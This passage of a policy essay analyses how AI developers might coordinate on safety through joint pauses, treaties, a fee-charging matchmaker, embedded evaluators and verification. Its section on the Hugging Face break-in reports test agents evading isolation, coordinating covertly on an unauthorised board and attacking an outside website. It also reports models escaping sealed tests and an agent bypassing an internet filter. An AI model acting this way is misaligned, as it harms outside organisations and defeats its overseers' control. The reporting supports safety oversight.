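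AI development differs considerably from nuclear power, though. In 1979 most nuclear operators had a local monopoly, and state regulators set their prices, so an operator lost little by showing another how it ran its plant. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. No American regulator licenses AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

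Safety was also good for the operators' business, because a well-run plant spends less time shut down. American reactors went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, though inspections weren't the only reason. The institute wanted operators to run their plants better and never needed them to produce less electricity, so it is a more encouraging precedent for common standards than for an agreement to slow down.

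### Pausing together when a model fails a test

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks by September 2026, but apparently not a broader agreement to slow development. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a limited form of slowdown, in which a dangerous test result at one company would lead that company and the others to pause.

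Felstead describes their scheme in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
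5. Work resumes only when the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

A company that stops to fix a problem would normally fall behind its rivals. Under this arrangement, its closest rivals would stop too, and in return it would have to pause when one of their models failed.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise a pause among AI developers. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, without having promised to. They could sign a contract with each other and pay a third party to run the tests. They could each make an agreement with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any model failed. Or a government could make pausing a legal requirement. Felstead thinks the contract would carry a considerable risk under American competition law, but complying with a legal requirement wouldn't.

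A shared auditor would need more authority than outside assessors usually have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that began examining its safeguards in November 2026. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, an auditor's findings about OpenAI could halt work at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

The pause would set some companies back more than others. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and its newest model fails a test. Google has no similar model yet, so it has nothing to pause and can keep working until it catches up. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader can accept this if it trusts the rival to stop once it has caught up. A leader without that trust has a reason to avoid failing the test, perhaps by not looking very hard for dangerous capabilities. That would be harder if an outsider ran the tests.

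Warning rivals that a model has a dangerous capability can also help them, because they learn that such a model is possible, much as DeepSeek could see from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models worked. The participants would keep the details secret, but a developer outside the scheme could still hear about the result and would have no duty to pause.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Under a coordinated pause, each company keeps its own project. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised instead to give up its project and help a rival if that rival was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

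The promise follows from OpenAI's mission, which the Charter counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else build AGI that benefits everyone. In principle, then, OpenAI could succeed even if a rival built AGI first. But as Felstead points out, the Charter doesn't say which projects would qualify or how anyone would judge whether they were close to building AGI. OpenAI could probably always find a reason to exclude a particular rival.

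The present standing of OpenAI's Charter is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the Charter part of their conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states a slightly stronger condition, that the company will use those principles.

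Six months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI that didn't include the promise. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission at the time in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. But Altman said he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work.

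OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise either. In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain found that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, including the promise, but that the company had given little public indication of how it regarded the obligation. The campaign wanted OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission whether it was still committed to the promise and how it had prepared.

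The restructuring may have made the promise a little easier to keep. The California memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. If helping a rival counted as a safety decision, the cost to investors wouldn't be a valid reason to refuse. But the directors would first have to agree that it was a safety decision and that the rival qualified. The attorneys general might go to court if they thought OpenAI was ignoring the conditions of the restructuring, though a judge would have trouble enforcing a promise with no defined trigger.

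OpenAI's promise, even if sincere, applies only when another developer is ahead, and OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that each could claim to lead. The promise would therefore help least in a near tie. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a near tie is also the most dangerous situation when all teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader then takes the least care.

Every developer could promise to help whichever careful company got ahead. That would prevent a desperate race at the end between the leader and the rest. But it could make the earlier competition fiercer, because the company that pulled ahead would gain its rivals' staff and computers as well as the technology.

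### A single laboratory

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want researchers from many countries or companies to work in one institution. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954, when accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone. People compare two very different proposals to CERN.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an "AI Safety Project", a laboratory that would give safety researchers a lot of computing power and access to developers' advanced models. The companies could use the results and would give up little independence, but the project wouldn't stop them from racing. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a model while it is still in development.

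The other proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would replace the race with an international body, the only organization allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its member governments would ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still sell less advanced systems, but they would lose the part of the business they now spend the most to win.

The ban is essential to this version because without it, a joint laboratory that built advanced AI would be one more competitor, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. But the ban would also give whoever controlled the laboratory extraordinary power and leave no equally advanced rival to notice the laboratory's mistakes. A thief would also need to break into only one place.

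A country could also leave a joint AGI laboratory, take its secret methods home, and start racing again from a much better position. Leaving CERN would give a country no such advantage, because CERN publishes its discoveries.

### A treaty between governments

Under a treaty, the companies would stay separate, but governments would make the most important decisions. For example, the United States and China might agree to forbid training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Each would pass a law binding its own developers and let the other check that it was enforcing the law. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is an elaborate proposal of this kind.

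American developers would get a limit on their Chinese competitors, which no agreement among themselves can provide. Courts and regulators could punish a company that broke the rules. But if a government helped its companies to cheat, only other governments could respond, with measures such as trade sanctions or, under Plan A, the destruction of data centres.

A limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly and negotiate again each time.

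Governments can also withdraw from treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A country might leave an AI treaty just when its developers were close to a breakthrough, and by then AI could be advancing fast enough for much to change in three months.

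Negotiations may take years. Rai reports that OpenAI has asked for an American-led effort to develop global technical standards for frontier AI. This is less ambitious, and governments could start on it sooner, but a technical standard binds nobody until a government or company adopts it.

### When cooperation speeds up the race

Different forms of cooperation between AI developers can have nearly opposite effects on safety. If OpenAI and Google pooled their data and computing power, both could probably build better models sooner, while an agreement to pause would delay those models.

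Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to make developers pay for the harm that pooling does. The proposal builds on a 2025 model by Tan, in which two companies each decide when to release a powerful AI. Going first costs I. The AI is worth V if it works, and the follower gets a share S of that value while the leader gets the rest. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise both companies suffer damage D. This gives two thresholds:

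- A company would rather be first than second once V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).
- Being first is better than nobody releasing anything only once V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

D doesn't appear in the lower threshold because a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Fear of disaster therefore gives neither company a reason to let the other go first.

With invented values of I = 10, S = 0.2, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the thresholds are about 21 and 47. At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2, while both would get zero if neither released its AI. Each still rushes to be first, because coming second is worse. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "Suicide Region".

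Now suppose each company's project is worth 20, just below that range, and that pooling resources would raise the value of each by 10%, to 22. The deal adds 4 to the projects' combined value, but it also pushes both companies past the lower threshold and into a race that neither will profit from.

Whether a joint project helps or harms safety therefore depends on what the companies share. Sharing computing power set aside for safety tests should do little to speed up their next models, but sharing training data or model designs could speed them up a lot. If OpenAI kept its promise to assist a leading rival, it would both help and harm safety, because there would be one fewer company in the race but the leader would go faster. That might still be worthwhile if the leader used its longer lead to work on safety.

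Kapelko assumes that direct deals between developers are rare because they are expensive to arrange. There are so few developers that they already know who the others are, but they still have to work out which of their data, chips and methods would be useful together and agree who owns the results. They also have to write a contract without giving away secrets before anyone signs, and check that the other side keeps to it. If all this would cost more than the developers would gain from a deal, they won't make one.

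A matchmaker specialising in this work could bring the cost close to zero. By itself, that would make the race more dangerous, because more deals would go ahead. So the matchmaker would charge a Pigouvian fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others.

To calculate it, Kapelko sets π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety research and τ is how long that research goes on before release. Losing a small amount of time lowers the chance of safety by λe^(−λτ) per unit of time lost. If a project's value grows at rate μ and pooling multiplies it by k, each company reaches its release threshold about (k − 1)/μ sooner. Kapelko adds the two companies' lost time together and multiplies by the damage, which gives

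fee = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D.

In the example, four years of safety research give an 80% chance of safety, so λ is about 0.4 a year. If μ is 0.5 a year, a 10% gain brings each release forward by about 0.2 years, or 0.4 for the two companies. The fee is then about 0.08 × 0.4 × 100 = 3.2. The companies would still go ahead, because they would keep 0.8 of their gain. If a disaster were twice as costly, the fee would be 6.4 and they would call off the deal, which is the right outcome when the deal does more harm than good. The fee may be too high, however. If the danger depends only on when the first AI comes out, the time lost is 0.2 years and the fee should be half as large.

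The matchmaker would spend the money on alignment research, which would make a safe release more likely. Kapelko proves that enough deals would close the dangerous range, but only if the research doesn't also make AI much more capable. If the research adds to capability beyond a critical level, no number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the mathematics, even a small contribution to capability makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. Kapelko would fund only projects that score low on a measure of how closely they track general capability, but concedes that researchers still dispute how much some kinds of work, such as studying the inner workings of models, help safety.

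Nobody knows the size of D either, and Kapelko compares estimating it to estimating the social cost of carbon. The participants would vote on the fee, directly or through delegates, so the companies paying it would have an interest in a low estimate.

The proposal is also voluntary. A company will pay the fee only if a direct deal would cost more, and Kapelko relies on the threat of exclusion from future deals to stop companies from going around the matchmaker. That threat is weak against companies that can make deals without a matchmaker. Google and Anthropic have already arranged tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing and investment between themselves without paying a fee for any danger this might add.

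## What have developers done together so far?

AI developers have been making joint safety promises since 2023, and by October 2026 at least one developer had outside researchers working in its offices with much the same access as its own staff. But there is no clear public case of a developer slowing down because a rival had agreed to do the same.

### A forum, and a promise in Seoul

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research, publishes advice on testing and runs the information-sharing agreement of March 2025. It cannot make a member delay a model.

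Sixteen companies promised more in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. Each was to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, describing which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks to a tolerable level.

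Each company decided for itself which risks were intolerable, so two companies could both keep the promise while taking very different risks. By spring 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

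Those grades are for what the companies wrote, and it's harder for outsiders to tell whether the companies follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right.

### Rivals test each other's models

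In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results on the same day. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up answers, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but got more wrong.

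Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. The two companies could evidently fight over business and still cooperate on safety. But they didn't make the tests routine, and the binding agreement they negotiated in September 2026 fell through.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

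In 2023, Anthropic unilaterally promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It removed that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

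There is a reasonable case for the change. Slowing down alone usually does little good in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and rivals have little reason to trust a promise that a company would break under pressure. But the new condition makes Anthropic's restraint depend on being well ahead, which it isn't, and gives OpenAI and Google no reason to hold back. A commitment to pause if its rivals did would have given them one.

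OpenAI had already loosened its rules in a similar way. In April 2025, it said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and code.

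Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the agents as trying to cheat on a benchmark, but METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of outside organisations.

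These incidents exposed a gap in outside testing of AI models. Until recently, developers often gave testers a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo sells safety services and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right.

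Testers also had limited freedom to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

The most forceful response has come from the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on those claims yet.

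### Calls to slow down

The petition by AI company employees discussed earlier, called *Pacing the Frontier*, bound nobody, and the companies themselves didn't sign it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own appeal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps:

1. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, meaning independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
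2. The industry would coordinate on the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps require others to agree, so Anthropic could only call for them.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes".

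### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

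METR is a more independent evaluator. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six people, with office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

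OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with much narrower terms. It signed agreements with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
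| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research says it will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. It is less clear whether everyone has started. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo didn't give a start date.

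Apollo can examine only agreed claims about particular models and periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. Apollo may tell the public how the restrictions limited its conclusions, which at least makes it harder for OpenAI to present a partial inspection as a full one.

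The assessors' access clearly falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

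In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a middle view that seems fair: the assessors are credible, the investigations are worth doing and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily, but the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to a weaker promise it had made at the White House and didn't mention Altman's.

### What METR found at Anthropic

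METR was already examining Anthropic before the October announcement. From August to late October, it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators.

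METR's findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test results, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

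The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Even so, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

METR also checked Anthropic against the company's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She read the evidence as showing that a threshold that Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration"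 had already been crossed.

None of this means that Anthropic broke a promise, because it had dropped its own pledge to pause in February and Amodei's essay committed it only to admitting evaluators. The inspection also served some of its purpose, since METR published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. But the public has to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious argument, and it means that the race between developers is making the checks on it harder to verify.

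### A standards authority without a government behind it

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on it.

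Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint body, but the effort stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which 李 summarised in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

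So the companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. Their new body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to fulfil their existing voluntary promises, which would address the problem with the Seoul commitments.

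The planners hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would share the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. They didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of openly available models, though the rules could later cover a model that became capable enough. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel", a charge that raises questions of competition law.

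The comparison with FINRA is weaker than it sounds. American law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency has to approve its rules. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. The nuclear operators' institute struggled with Peach Bottom for years even though it had a regulator's backing.

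The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There appears to be no reliable report yet that they have formally founded it.

### The White House accord gets its dates

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises, under which each company would monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring worked. An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board would provide further checks.

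The accord covers Meta and xAI, which the three-company plan doesn't. But it has no terms on how fast anyone may develop AI, so it is closer to a common standard than to an agreement on pacing. Each company chooses its own controls and auditor.

On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some deadlines, which CNA lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
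- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review how well it is complying.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the deadlines are for setting up the checks, and none requires an auditor to finish or publish an audit. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have the standards to be audited against.

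It also isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The administration could publicly embarrass a company, and it showed over the summer that it could hold back individual models, but it hasn't tied that power to the accord.

### Pauses for a company's own reasons

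Developers did hold back work several times in 2026:

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and the dangers of its next model |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and several weeks of its riskier kinds of training | Its own models' break-ins |
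| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Agents getting round internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits |
| By September | Meta | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes OpenAI's September pause to an agent that got past a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The information on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new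 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Zuckerberg himself described Meta's delay.

The companies probably lost something by pausing, as OpenAI said it did with its September pause. These pauses are evidence that companies can restrain themselves despite competition, at least when their own systems have just alarmed them.

But every pause followed a problem with the company's own models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it didn't make this depend on what Anthropic or Google did.

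The companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the accord and within a week of OpenAI's pause, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google and OpenAI limited who could use their new models at first, and no pledge forbade any of these releases. Still, the release dates show no sign that one company's pause slowed another.

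### Has anyone slowed down because a rival would?

If restraint depended on rivals, one developer would delay a training run on condition that another delayed a similar one, or would stop when a rival's model failed a danger test, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. No pause in the table worked this way. Developers might have a private understanding, but the three leading companies' safety talks in September apparently didn't go that far.

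Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. He was stating only one company's intentions, which the pause two days later partly backed up. Hassabis and Amodei had said in January that they would favour a pause if everyone else joined, but nobody has tested whether they would. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and help a careful rival has never taken effect.

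The conditions that companies have written into their policies mostly allow them to do less when a competitor does less. Anthropic's lead requirement and OpenAI's clause about careless rivals both work this way. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the others, and these conditions let a company match a rival's carelessness.

The nearest thing to reciprocal restraint so far is Altman's promise, made within days of Amodei's essay, to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Anthropic moved first without conditions, and OpenAI, its closest rival, followed. However, admitting inspectors is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of progress, and OpenAI's version fell short of what Altman had promised. Anthropic would have to consider that shortfall if it were deciding whether to trust OpenAI with a bargain that required a larger sacrifice.

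## How could a developer know its rivals are keeping an agreement?

Some of OpenAI's assessors published their terms, so anyone could see that OpenAI had given its assessors less access than Altman promised. A promise to slow down would be much harder to check. OpenAI could keep selling the same models while it privately trained a far better one, and Anthropic might not find out until the better model went on sale.

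### What would someone have to check?

A pacing agreement of the kind Amodei proposed would govern what happens inside each company. It might limit the computing power used for training, the kind of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. It could also set capability thresholds, as OpenAI has proposed, and require a minimum level of safety spending.

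A developer that relied on its rivals' released products would find out late, if at all, whether they were keeping an agreement. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, which no rival could have bought and tested. OpenAI has also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so competitors may never be able to judge that model's capabilities from a product. The use of AI in research is even harder to detect from outside. METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic was moving only because it saw internal data and interviewed staff.

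Safety spending is hard to define. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. That money could pay for research into whether models hide their goals or for filters that keep a chatbot polite to customers, so an auditor could confirm the total without knowing whether it had made anything safer.

### How much delay can an agreement survive?

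Fudenberg and Koh add hidden progress to their model of two firms that can race or pace. New capability stays inside a firm for a lag of L before it earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. Suppose both firms pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other going too fast. A firm that cheats can race for L before its rival notices. If racing firms advance at speed 1 and pacing firms at speed g, the cheater gains a lead of (1 − g)L and keeps it for good.

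Their Proposition 4 gives the result at different levels of danger:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high, but the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing as long as L is no longer than a limit, L*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing at any lag.

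Better monitoring therefore helps only in the middle region, where both firms want joint restraint but each would cheat if it could hide the cheating for long enough. Even there, both firms racing is still an equilibrium however quickly cheating is detected, so monitoring makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

The earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7, falls in this region. While the rival is still pacing, a cheat's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard together reduce the value of future profits at a rate of 3.7, for a net decline of 2.2. Once the rival starts racing too, the cheat's profits grow at a rate of only 1, and the net decline is 2.7. The value of cheating is therefore

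B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(−2.2L)/2.7.

The first term is what the cheat earns before its rival responds, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Pacing forever is worth P(0) = 0.4. Setting the two equal gives

0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L) = 0.4, so e^(−2.2L) = 0.648 and L* ≈ 0.197.

If progress becomes visible after 0.1 units of time, cheating is worth 0.387 and neither firm wants to try it. If it becomes visible only after 0.3 units, cheating is worth 0.411 and the agreement fails.

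One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and Fudenberg and Koh don't give it a calendar length. The agreement survives only if the rival can respond within 0.197 units. In that time, a cheating firm builds a lead of about 0.1 units of capability, which raises its profits by about 22%.

At the 10% annual discount rate used earlier, the limit would be about six years, but that assumes AI profits respond very slowly to progress. Suppose instead that a company's own progress would multiply its profits by nine in a year (α = 2.2), and that equal progress by its rival would cancel nearly all of that gain (β = 2.15). With the same discount rate, and safety research again advancing at half racing speed, the limit is about eight months if the hazard is 10% a year and about three months if it is 5%. These inputs are also invented, but they show that a fiercely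 competitive industry may need quick checks.

Real companies might need even quicker checks than the firms in the theoretical model. A cheating firm in that model can't exceed a maximum speed, but a real developer could use its hidden AI system to speed up research on the next one. The theoretical model also assumes that hidden systems create no danger until a firm deploys them, but the one that attacked Hugging Face was dangerous before deployment.

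### Can knowing more about rivals make things worse?

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team can't make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same.

In Fudenberg and Koh's "Racing to Ruin", firms can change speed at any time, so a firm that sees a rival's progress can punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the question of how firms respond to what they see doesn't arise in a static model. Information about rivals therefore supports restraint when firms are already holding back and can react to a breach. Otherwise, it may mainly show them who is losing. METR's finding that Anthropic's research had sped up would be a useful warning under a pacing agreement, but without an agreement, OpenAI's obvious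 response is to go faster.

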